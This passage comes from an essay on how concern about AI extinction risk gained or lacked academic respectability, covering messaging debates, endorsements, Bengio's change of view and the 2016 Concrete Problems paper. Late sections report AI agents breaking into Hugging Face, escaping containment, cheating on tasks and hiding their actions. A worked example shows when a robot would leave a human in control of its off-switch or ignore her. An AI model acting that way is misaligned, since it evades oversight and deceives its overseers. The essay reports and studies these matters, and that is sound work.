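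MIRI's supporters did not always help it. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had argued that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity because its goal was so important. He had rejected this argument in 2012, and noted then that MIRI's most prominent people rejected it too.

Like the student, Karnofsky thought that withholding money from MIRI would probably help its mission more than giving it. But the student wanted MIRI's staff to change what they said in public, while Karnofsky wanted better arguments and a better organisation. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's complaints and generally agreed with them. He said MIRI had never clearly answered the mistaken ones in writing. A gentler tone would not have resolved either the valid complaints or the mistaken ones.

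### The case for speaking bluntly

Yudkowsky thinks careful speech can make a subject seem more disreputable. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote a sober essay on the dangers of advanced AI. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter, and later remarked that building AGI was "summoning the demon". Yudkowsky credits Musk with breaking the silence about AGI. He thinks Hawking sounded as if he was trying hard to be serious, which led people to infer that they could easily embarrass themselves by discussing the subject. Musk didn't seem to care, and when journalists tried to treat his remark as a gaffe, nobody would back them up.

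This is plausible but hard to check. In Granovetter's model, the last person to speak before a cascade seems to have caused it, even though it also needed everyone who spoke earlier. Musk spoke after Hawking, and might have had no effect if Hawking had not gone first. Yudkowsky himself mentions that Musk's good reputation and recent news about AI helped.

Musk's remarks may have made AI risk easier for journalists to discuss but harder for a master's student in a machine learning laboratory. Krueger found AI researchers more hostile after the publicity of 2014.

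In 2022, Rob Bensinger cited Musk's example to support his advice to be "way too blunt" about AGI. Another guarded statement does little to help researchers who can't tell which thoughts are acceptable, because it suggests that its author can't tell either.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, argued at greater length in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people are very good at picking up social cues. In his view, listeners tend to treat the idea of extinction as shameful if you seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if you present it as an obvious and serious threat.

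Soares once had dinner with an elected official and encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe humanity out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares's main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he was about to publish with Yudkowsky. They sought comments from about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there wasn't time. They also approached people they were remotely connected to, such as a friend of a friend's father. Nearly all thought the subject important, and most offered an endorsement.

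Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities contacted without an introduction answered, and that most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. Most people who work in AI also declined, and their opinions matter most for judging whether bluntness attracts experts. They may have disagreed with the book, worried about their employers, or been busy.

Even the praise doesn't show that bluntness works better than caution, because nobody sent the same people a more cautious book. AI had also become far more capable by 2025, so a national security expert who had noticed might have welcomed almost any clear book on the subject.

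Soares's political example is also inconclusive. SB 1047 was a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had not been frank enough. Politicians talked about AI as an ordinary industry that regulation might hold back, and he thought they could hardly do otherwise, because someone who expects everyone to die but asks for an annual report seems suspicious. He admits that the outcome fits both views.

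Soares and the student of 2010 disagree less than one might expect. When Soares calls for courage, he is talking about what people say, not how they say it, and he grants that listeners resent arrogance and overconfidence. One of his readers rejected the book's thesis but agreed with him about shame, and pointed out that people can state a milder belief just as plainly. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would follow Soares's advice by saying so. If every AI researcher did the same, the public would hear a wide range of estimates, most of them less alarming than the title of his book.

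### The cost of a false alarm

By mid-2023, many prominent scientists and company leaders had publicly warned that AI might cause extinction. That year, a member of the existential risk community suggested in a note on the Effective Altruism Forum that the campaign might have succeeded too soon.

The writer thought AI that could threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, though it might come earlier. If it took that long, people in 2028 would have seen the benefits of AI and some of the ordinary harms its critics had predicted, but nothing close to a catastrophe. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would look silly and be harder to persuade again as the real danger approached. The writer advised advocates to make clear that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and to avoid antagonising researchers who work on present harms, since those researchers would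 probably appear to have been right.

The more confident a warning is, the more trust an expert loses if it proves to be a false alarm. Suppose a listener thinks an expert is equally likely to understand AI or to be an alarmist whose warnings mean nothing. The expert puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 90%, and ten years pass safely. A safe decade had only a 10% chance if he understood AI, but was certain if he was an alarmist. The listener's trust in him should therefore fall from 50% to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. If he had said 30%, it would fall only to 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or about 41%.

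So an expert who puts the risk at 30% has a practical reason, as well as an honest one, not to round it up to near-certainty. But an expert who believes it is 90% cannot honestly avoid the loss. Nor can he expect much credit if he is right, because no one would survive to see a prediction of extinction come true.

Soares and Yudkowsky's title avoids part of this problem because it gives no date. It is a prediction about what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence, so ten years without superintelligence would not contradict it. Readers may still remember it as a failed prediction, especially if advocates also talk about the next three years.

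Readers of the 2023 note disagreed about whether people would lose interest. One expected AI to keep doing impressive things, so that its importance would be even more obvious by 2033. The note's writer accepted this as a strong counter-argument. Another reader thought people would enjoy the benefits, suffer few serious harms, and blame the "doomers" for slowing down something wonderful. AI's rapid progress has so far favoured the first prediction, but people could both believe that AI is important and resent those who warned them about it.

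### What tests of messages have found

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested what might move the general public. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They then asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each offering four messages chosen at random. A message scored around zero if people picked it as most likely to make them act about as often as they picked it as least likely.

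Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers that nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

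The method only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so it doesn't measure whether any of them would make people sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, and one of those on mental health, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, accounted for most of that theme's poor score. Better-written messages about extinction might have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style.

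Polls find that around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet few rank AI high among the world's problems. That low ranking is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to start a mass movement by talking about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots, though they warn that search data are volatile. They recommend campaigning on harms people already worry about and then pressing for rules that would also help against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release.

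Soares thinks listeners can tell when someone talks about one danger because he is worried about another. The survey couldn't test this, because respondents saw only the messages, not a speaker whose sincerity they could judge. Trippenbach and colleagues concede another weakness in the plan, which is that a campaign about children may win parental controls for chatbots and nothing more.

None of this shows how scholars would react. A message that persuades someone to sign a petition might seem sentimental to a machine learning professor, who might prefer a technical argument that would bore most other people. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports a small test of this that Vael Gates helped run in 2022. About 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences went through eight introductions to AI safety and rated how much they liked each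 one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers preferred a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They gave the lowest ratings to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI, and didn't much like an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. People in effective altruism admired both, so advocates may be poor judges of what appeals to researchers. In their comments, the researchers repeatedly asked to hear from people who work on AI and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk.

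This fits the advice to be careful better than the advice to be blunt, but it is weak evidence for either. The participants knew who had written each piece and received the pieces in a set order. The pieces also differed in subject, style and author, so their frankness about extinction may not explain the ratings. Gates's own talk was one of the eight and ranked second.

The test also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A reader pointed out that the popular pieces tended to be less direct about extinction, and that researchers drawn in by a gentle introduction may end up working on problems that have little to do with extinction. Field's later experiment did measure opinions, but found no reliable change.

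Settling the dispute would require a relatively small experiment. Someone would write two versions of one technical argument, one guarded and one plain, with the same evidence and the same estimate of the danger. Researchers would each read one version, and a few months later the experimenter would ask whether they had read anything more on the subject or mentioned it to a colleague.

### Scholars and the 2025 book

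Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the boldest trial of blunt speech so far, but there is little evidence of how academics received it. Reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, were neither hostile nor convinced. They noted that the book often uses "fairy tales, parables, and science fiction", and found the results entertaining and "generally facially plausible". They also sympathised with how hard it is to prove anything about a machine that may never exist and might work in ways nobody can foresee.

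The reviewers felt qualified to assess only the claims about the many times in history when people have played down or ignored a catastrophic risk. This was fair for a book on a technical subject, but it leaves AI researchers to judge the central argument, and most of them had declined to comment when Soares and Yudkowsky asked. The parables may not help with this audience either. An author can be completely frank about extinction without telling fairy tales, and the researchers in Gates's test wanted evidence.

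A few people with technical knowledge did respond under their own names. Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist, offered preliminary thoughts on a draft of the book in a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. So at least one scholar with a reputation to lose was willing to discuss it in public. Adler, in a piece with the same title, called the book an accessible explanation of why superintelligence would be hard to control, and said he had learned from it after nearly a decade in AI safety and security. But Adler already worked in the field, so his praise doesn't show that the book could draw in people who had stayed away.

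Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) were much less impressed. They are not writing as academics, and they are not neutral, since critics have told them that their work will destroy the world. They suggested that a book with such a title should be full of evidence, and questioned whether it was. But they also wrote that it is the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, and that they had previously had no standard argument to answer. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that MIRI's arguments were too vague to refute.

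## Did famous scientists and universities make the subject respectable?

Advocates who don't want to change their message can look for someone more respectable to deliver it. If scholars avoid a subject because it could damage their reputations, as Price's idea of a reputation trap suggests, a person or university with a secure reputation can make it safer for others by taking it up first.

### The Cambridge centre

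In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Price traces his own interest to a taxi he shared in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who supported MIRI. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, and he was impressed that Tallinn had spent his career in software. Price wrote in 2013 that he had yet to see a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn, but he thought somebody should look into the risk.

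Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, then master of Trinity College, and arranged for Tallinn to lecture in Cambridge in February 2012. He recalls in *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024) that some of the hosts worried that the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series.

When Price remarked that people thought such subjects flakey, Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important. Price writes that the founders decided their centre could be a "reputational counterweight", using the reputation of Cambridge and of the centre's distinguished supporters to push neglected risks away from the fringe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded in November 2012, according to Cambridge's submission to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of British university research.

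Price told Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that the founders had deliberately picked extremely well-respected people for their advisory board "to counter any perception of flakiness". The board included Stephen Hawking and leading figures in AI, synthetic biology and economics. Price thought the plan was working, and said AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic in two years, "partly thanks to CSER" (the centre).

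The centre had no premises at the time and hardly any research of its own to show, and its first three postdoctoral researchers had yet to start. If it had already changed attitudes, it had done so through the reputation of its name and its contacts. But Price was judging his own project, and several other things had happened in those two years. By 2024 he was more cautious, writing that it would be difficult to disentangle the forces that had moved AI risk towards the centre of attention, and that the work in Cambridge "may have played some part".

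A distinguished board can reassure scholars who are afraid of looking like cranks, because it shows that people can take the subject seriously and remain eminent. But a board can be filled even if very few eminent people take the subject seriously. If only 1 in 50 of the world's 5,000 most respected scientists had thought AI risk deserved attention, the founders would still have had 100 people to choose from, enough for several boards.

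The centre also made AI risk look more respectable by studying it alongside climate change, synthetic biology and geoengineering, which it took on under Rees's influence. It opened its seminar series with a debate on experiments that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch calculated that a year of this research in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith, who had co-authored one of the disputed studies, argued that the knowledge was essential for preparing for a natural pandemic. Other scientists could check Lipsitch's assumptions and redo his calculation, but nobody could offer a comparable figure for AI. Studying the two dangers in the same centre therefore improved AI risk's image more than it improved the evidence.

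Price and his colleagues wanted to make only some alarming ideas respectable, and hoped to find out which neglected risks people could safely leave alone. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that designer bacteria worried him most and that AI seemed comparatively far-fetched. When the centre won a large grant in 2015, it devoted one of five subprojects to the culture of science. In its application, the centre conceded that many far-fetched dangers might turn out to be negligible, but argued that researchers should consider a wide range of them at first. The 2017 workshop at which researchers with damaged reputations spoke was part of this work. Its organisers asked how one might protect "useful fringe-dwellers from science's own immune system", and whether one could build them a "Maverick Room". Scientists would presumably be happy to protect useful mavericks, but it is hard to tell in advance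 which ones will be useful.

### Endorsements from the wrong specialists

Stuart Russell began to speak publicly about AI risk in 2013. The following spring he, Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, prompted by a Hollywood film starring Johnny Depp. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction was tempting but could be the worst mistake in history.

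They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines that surpassed people could go on to improve their own design, as Good had said. They also argued that if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply promise to leave the lights on, but that the world was responding to AI in more or less that way.

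In the article, they complained that little serious research took place outside four non-profit institutes, listing the Cambridge centre first. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) said that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the centre's advisory board. Tegmark had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, another of the four. Someone who heard of the centre and then read the article might have thought that two separate groups of eminent people were worried, when they were largely the same people.

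Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared a few months later. Burden et al. note that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and think its publicity may have contributed to the rapid growth in research and funding that followed. Krueger, however, remembers AI researchers often dismissing the book as "philosophy". Bostrom is a philosopher, but calling the book philosophy doesn't identify a mistake in his reasoning.

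Russell was clearly an AI researcher, and had co-written the standard textbook. Krueger was excited that Russell had spoken out, and thinks this should have ended the claim that no serious person was worried. But people in the circles where Krueger worked dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher. GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", mostly meant programs that reason with symbols and rules written by people. Krueger's colleagues trained neural networks, which learn from examples and had been the more successful approach since 2012.

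A deep learning researcher could reasonably prefer forecasts from someone who had built neural networks to Russell's, since a person who has spent decades on older methods may be a poor judge of how soon neural networks will match people. But Russell's main worry was that a very capable machine might pursue a goal that its designers had specified badly. This worry doesn't depend on how the machine works, so researchers may have been wrong to dismiss it because of his specialty.

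Newspaper readers saw Russell as a leading expert on AI, but deep learning researchers saw him as part of a tradition they had just defeated. They were more impressed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who would share the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. According to Krueger, all three played down the danger when the press asked them about it. He thinks it would have spoiled a long-awaited triumph to consider that the success of their research might be bad news.

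In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI risk. An open letter connected with the meeting called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and many leading AI researchers signed it. The letter did not mention extinction, which made it easier to sign. The signatures showed that many respected people supported work on AI safety, but they were little evidence of how many of those people feared a catastrophe.

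Around the same time, Andrew Ng, one of the best-known people in machine learning, compared fear of superintelligent machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His dismissive comparison makes a point about timing, which is that Mars could become overcrowded one day, but it makes no sense to plan for that before anyone has landed. One can reply that some preparations take decades. A more distinguished list of supporters doesn't answer his objection, because it gives him no reason to think that the machines are any closer.

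From about 2016, Krueger met a polite lack of interest at conferences, which is roughly what one might expect support from famous scientists to achieve. If Russell and Hawking take a subject seriously, it is harder to laugh at a student who does the same, but a computer vision researcher has no particular reason to stop working on computer vision.

### Bengio and Hinton

Bengio is the best single case for comparing the influence of respected people with that of new AI systems, because he has explained at length why he changed his mind. His student Krueger had debated the arguments about AI risk with him in 2014, and Bengio later read Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) before it was published.

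In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay, Bengio writes that Russell's book made him more aware of the danger. He understood the argument intellectually, but he continued his research as before and still felt good about it. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also thought advanced AI would probably work quite differently from current methods, which would make it hard for safety researchers to design protections.

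OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4, released the following March, was better at reasoning, although it seemed to differ from earlier systems mainly in using more computing power and data. Bengio had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning would need new ingredients, and he had been working for two years on a method that might supply them. If scale alone could improve reasoning this much, and his method might provide some of what was still missing, human-level AI could be close. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that it was 5 to 20 years away.

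He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He found the change painful, telling TIME it was as if he had thought all his life that he was doing good and then learned that he had been building a bomb.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk freely about the dangers of AI. In a talk at Cambridge that month, according to Bengio's summary, he argued that machines built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass people, because digital hardware has advantages over brains. Copies of a program can study different material and then directly share what each has learned, whereas people have to explain things to one another, and speech carries only about 39 bits of information per second.

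Suppose one copy of a small neural network needs to pass on a billion numbers of 16 bits each. This would take 1.6 seconds over a connection that carries 10 billion bits per second, and 13 years at the speed of human speech. The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because people compress what they know into explanations rather than transmitting their brains number by number. But it shows why Hinton expected machines to learn faster than any group of people could.

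Bengio gives technical reasons for having thought the danger remote, and a psychological one for not examining those reasons more closely, but he hardly mentions fear of ridicule. Researchers want to believe that their work does good, and he thinks they brush aside the possibility that it could be very destructive, or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He repeated this in 2026, telling CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier but had focused on the good side of his work. A famous colleague can protect a researcher from embarrassment but does little to overcome this kind of reluctance.

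Bengio's essay also suggests that ordinary scientific caution can keep people quiet. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and he considered it conservative to play that down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. A scientist in Fermi's position may say nothing about a danger because he avoids claims he can't support, even if he doesn't care what anybody thinks of him.

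Bengio says something different about other people. In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), he said opinion had shifted radically since the 2023 letter, even among researchers, and that many people had been worried earlier but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged". This strongly supports the concern about image, because he knows the field extremely well and was once on the other side of the debate. He did not say how many people had told him this, or whether they told him before or after it became acceptable to say so.

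His recollections aren't entirely consistent either. He told University Affairs that in the early days "only a few nuts like me" had urged caution about AI, but in the essay he admits that he gave little thought to harmful uses for most of his career. He may have meant caution about advertising, since he had worried for some time that companies would use AI to influence people's choices.

### Names against machines

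Respected names do not seem to have been enough to change researchers' minds. In the years after 2014, Russell, Hawking and Bostrom had already spoken about the danger, but AI systems still made elementary mistakes. Money and researchers came into AI safety during those years, but the leading figures in deep learning either dismissed the danger or, like Bengio, thought a few people should study it while everyone else worked on more urgent things. Two of the three deep learning pioneers publicly warned of the danger in the first half of 2023, within about half a year of ChatGPT's release.

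Krueger, who was there throughout, draws the same conclusion. He had hoped the culture would change in the years around 2016. He thinks the next big change came instead from technology, when large language models showed AI researchers that problems the safety field had discussed for over a decade were real and mattered in practice.

The dates don't completely separate the effect of famous endorsements from that of progress in AI, because the endorsers were themselves reacting to that progress. Neural networks had begun their rise in 2012, before any of the endorsements, and the 2014 article relied on recent examples, including self-driving cars and the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Burden et al. credit both *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning with drawing people and money into the field.

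Bengio's case comes closer to a controlled comparison, because he encountered Russell's book endorsing the subject before he encountered ChatGPT. The book didn't change his course, but ChatGPT did within months. The book may still have helped, because when ChatGPT surprised him, he already knew an argument for why such machines might be dangerous. A researcher who had never heard that argument might just have been delighted.

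LeCun had access to the same machines as Hinton and Bengio but came to a different conclusion. He was the only one of the three not to sign the May 2023 statement about extinction, as Futurism reported, and he openly opposed a pause. Impressive machines and famous names therefore don't settle the matter, at least for a scholar who wants to follow the experts, because she could cite Hinton and Bengio if she was worried or LeCun if she wasn't.

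### The comet that hit Jupiter

Asteroid impacts went through a similar change of reputation. In 1980 a team led by Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate in physics, and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs, because they had found an unusual amount of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in clay from the right period. Many still found the idea that something similar could threaten people comical, and astronomers who wanted to search for dangerous objects complained of a "giggle factor". In 1992 a group convened by NASA recommended a worldwide search, but the project didn't get the money. The group had named it Spaceguard, after a system in a science-fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

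In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 strike Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as large as Earth. Members of Congress promptly asked NASA for a plan to catalogue objects that might hit Earth. In 1998, NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. Hollywood released two films about such impacts that same year, which evidently didn't deter NASA.

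A Nobel laureate and an official report had made the danger respectable to study, but a commitment to search for it came only after a visible collision. The preparation also mattered, because Congress could turn to people who had already worked out what to do.

Scientists could already estimate from craters how often large objects hit the Earth, so they learned little about the risk from the collision with Jupiter, but it made people imagine the danger more vividly. If that was enough to release the money, the earlier refusal probably had more to do with the subject's image than with its evidence. The AI case is different because ChatGPT gave Bengio a reason to expect human-level AI much sooner. Someone who changes his mind when the evidence changes may have had a fair reason for his earlier opinion, so the conversions of 2023 don't show that image had been holding everyone back.

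Cold fusion is the reverse case, in which a famous name arrived without any supporting event. Price reports that Google's experiments had "immediate and strongly positive" results for the field's reputation. Major laboratories could now say openly that they worked on the subject, the first public statements about two European research grants mentioned Google's interest, and an American government agency awarded $10 million to several teams. Google's money and skilled chemists surely helped too. Still, the field became more respectable while the best-known test of its central claim was coming out negative. A famous name can evidently get a subject studied whether or not the effect in question is real.

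### Endorsements from company leaders

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other notable people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading AI companies.

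After that, nobody could fairly say that only outsiders were worried, but the image survived. That July, in a passage quoted by Price, the Washington Post described the danger as "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture" and cited critics who found the claims closer to religion than research. Price objected that people such as Russell, who had given the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, were nowhere near the fringe, though he acknowledged that both sides included major figures.

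The company leaders also raised a new suspicion that warnings about AI risk were marketing, since a firm that says its product could end humanity is also saying that the product is powerful. *Nature*'s editorial expressed this suspicion, and hype ranked above existential risk among the worries in the London survey. Scholars who had avoided AI risk because it belonged to an odd subculture now had another reason to avoid it.

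Krueger calls the charge that AI risk is a corporate scam clearly false, since people worked on AI safety before Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He is right about where the idea came from, but a company can exploit an idea it didn't invent. The charge also fits some signatories much better than others. Bengio has spent most of his career at a university, and the danger he describes reflects badly on his life's work. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he writes that he would really like someone to convince him there is no need to worry.

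One way to judge an executive's sincerity is to look at what he risks by giving a warning. He risks almost nothing by signing a one-sentence statement, but could lose a great deal by calling for a slowdown, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did in September 2026. The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026) reported that he had support from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk. His call is harder to explain as advertising, though a determined sceptic could reply that each company loses less if its competitors slow down too, and that the leaders would keep their lead. CBS News noted that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and made many of its employees very rich. On 14 September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

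By then people could argue about something more concrete, the behaviour of the companies' own systems. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* describes the broad alarm after OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, in July. In 2024 Bengio had said there had not yet been an "AI Hiroshima". The break-in was far smaller than that, and the comet is a closer parallel, since people could see what had happened without suffering a catastrophe themselves.

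*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, begins with AI agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide what they had done. Few scientists without Bengio's reputation would have had the chance to tell the Council about these events. He told CBS News that the Hugging Face incident and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had both led him to expect things to go wrong sooner.

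In 2015 the Cambridge centre's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, complained that people wrongly believed a university simply hands over money if someone sets up a centre with famous people. Governments later responded to both Bengio's reputation and the break-in. On 16 September 2026, two months after the break-in, Canada and Germany awarded 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio had founded a year earlier to develop safer AI.

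## Did making the work look like ordinary science attract researchers?

A scholar who hears Hawking or Hinton warn about AI may still have no specific problem to work on. To change her research, she needs one she can study with the computers she has, write up for a conference and mention in job applications. From about 2016, some researchers tried to supply such problems and described them without mentioning extinction.

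The best-known attempt was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six people at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed machine learning systems. They thought people could discuss accidents without bringing in superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), made the same complaint about most earlier discussion.

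Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. In a podcast for the Future of Life Institute, he explained why he wrote something different (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He called his disagreement with people worried about superintelligence tactical. He was glad somebody was thinking about extreme scenarios, but he wanted problems on which a researcher could try an idea, see which part failed and try again.

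The response was warmer than Amodei had expected. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had often criticised talk of superintelligence, said "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mostly objected to vagueness. But the paper left out the claim Etzioni rejected, so his praise doesn't show that he had become more worried about extinction.

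### From a broken vase to an experiment

Bostrom's paperclip machine destroys the Earth because its goal doesn't include leaving the Earth intact. Amodei and colleagues describe an office cleaning robot with the same fault. Suppose it earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 0.1 points for each step (these numbers are illustrative). The direct route takes 4 steps but knocks over a vase, and going around the vase takes 6. The robot scores 9.6 by the direct route and 9.4 by the longer one, so it breaks the vase to gain 0.2 points.

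The robot's designer could subtract points for broken vases, but she would also have to think of electrical sockets, walls and everything else it might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest a general penalty for changing the surroundings. If the robot loses λ points for each object it changes, including the box, the direct route is worth 9.6 − 2λ, the route around the vase 9.4 − λ, and standing still 0. The robot goes around the vase if λ is between 0.2 and 9.4. With a smaller penalty it breaks the vase, and with a larger one it never moves the box.

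This doesn't work well if the robot measures change from how the room looked at the start. When somebody drinks her coffee, the cup is no longer full, so the robot loses points and has a reason to stop her. It is better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, since she would have drunk the coffee anyway. But standing still isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying something heavy.

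Amodei and colleagues proposed testing such penalties in a simple simulated world. An agent has to move a block past some vases, and nobody tells it to avoid them. The vases are placed at random each time, so it can't memorise a safe path. A researcher can count how many it breaks with and without the penalty. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a later version from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments. In that version, an agent must reach a goal without changing its surroundings irreversibly.

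Researchers can turn even the fear that a machine will resist being switched off into a short calculation. Amodei and colleagues mention work at Berkeley on machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance that an action will help its owner (worth 1) and a 40% chance that it will do harm (worth −1). If the robot acts, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it lets the owner decide first, and she knows whether the action would help or harm, she will switch the robot off when it would do harm (worth 0), so the expected value is 0.6. The robot therefore does better by leaving her in control of the switch. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain that it is right, and the robot may do better to ignore her if she often makes mistakes.

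A doctoral student can work on either problem without having an opinion on whether AI could end the world. But a penalty that saves vases in a simulation may not restrain a machine clever enough to get round it. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent that loses points for having influence over its surroundings might destroy a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it. Amodei told Conn that the same faults in a machine more powerful than people could produce scenarios like Bostrom's. He may be right, but experiments with simulated vases would not test that claim.

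Others thought the problems were not concrete enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 paper's five problems with real cases that fit their definitions, and finds that the framework leaves out important parts of what made those cases difficult.

### Posts, courses and money

Amodei and colleagues gave teachers material for their courses. Simon Fraser University's lecture notes on the paper, *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, say that stories about superintelligence strike many people as "more science-fiction than science", and then discuss the paper's example of a cleaning robot. *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, also covers the paper's five problems, using the example of a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats.

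Researchers also needed places to work and meet. In 2016 Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, and a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety. A centre in a computer science department can train doctoral students, and a workshop gives them somewhere to present their work. From about then, people were more polite to Krueger but showed little curiosity.

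Most of the money came from private donors. Transformer reports that American federal agencies had little interest in alignment research, and that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. Governments have since become more interested. A reader who replied to the article said that a £15 million grant programme from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, could pay for only half the projects it wanted to support. If so, more academics were willing to do such work than there was money for. Some of them may already have been doing similar research and described it in the terms of the grant.

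Fellowships offer money to people earlier in their careers. MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme on a mailing list for language researchers, offering twelve weeks of mentorship, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. It said 80% of those who had finished before 2025 now worked directly on AI safety or security. These terms are attractive even to a student who has never worried about AI, particularly as the programme can lead to a job.

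### Joining present and future concerns

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued that it was a mistake to divide people worried about AI into near-term and long-term camps. They wanted both groups to pay more attention to the connections between their problems.

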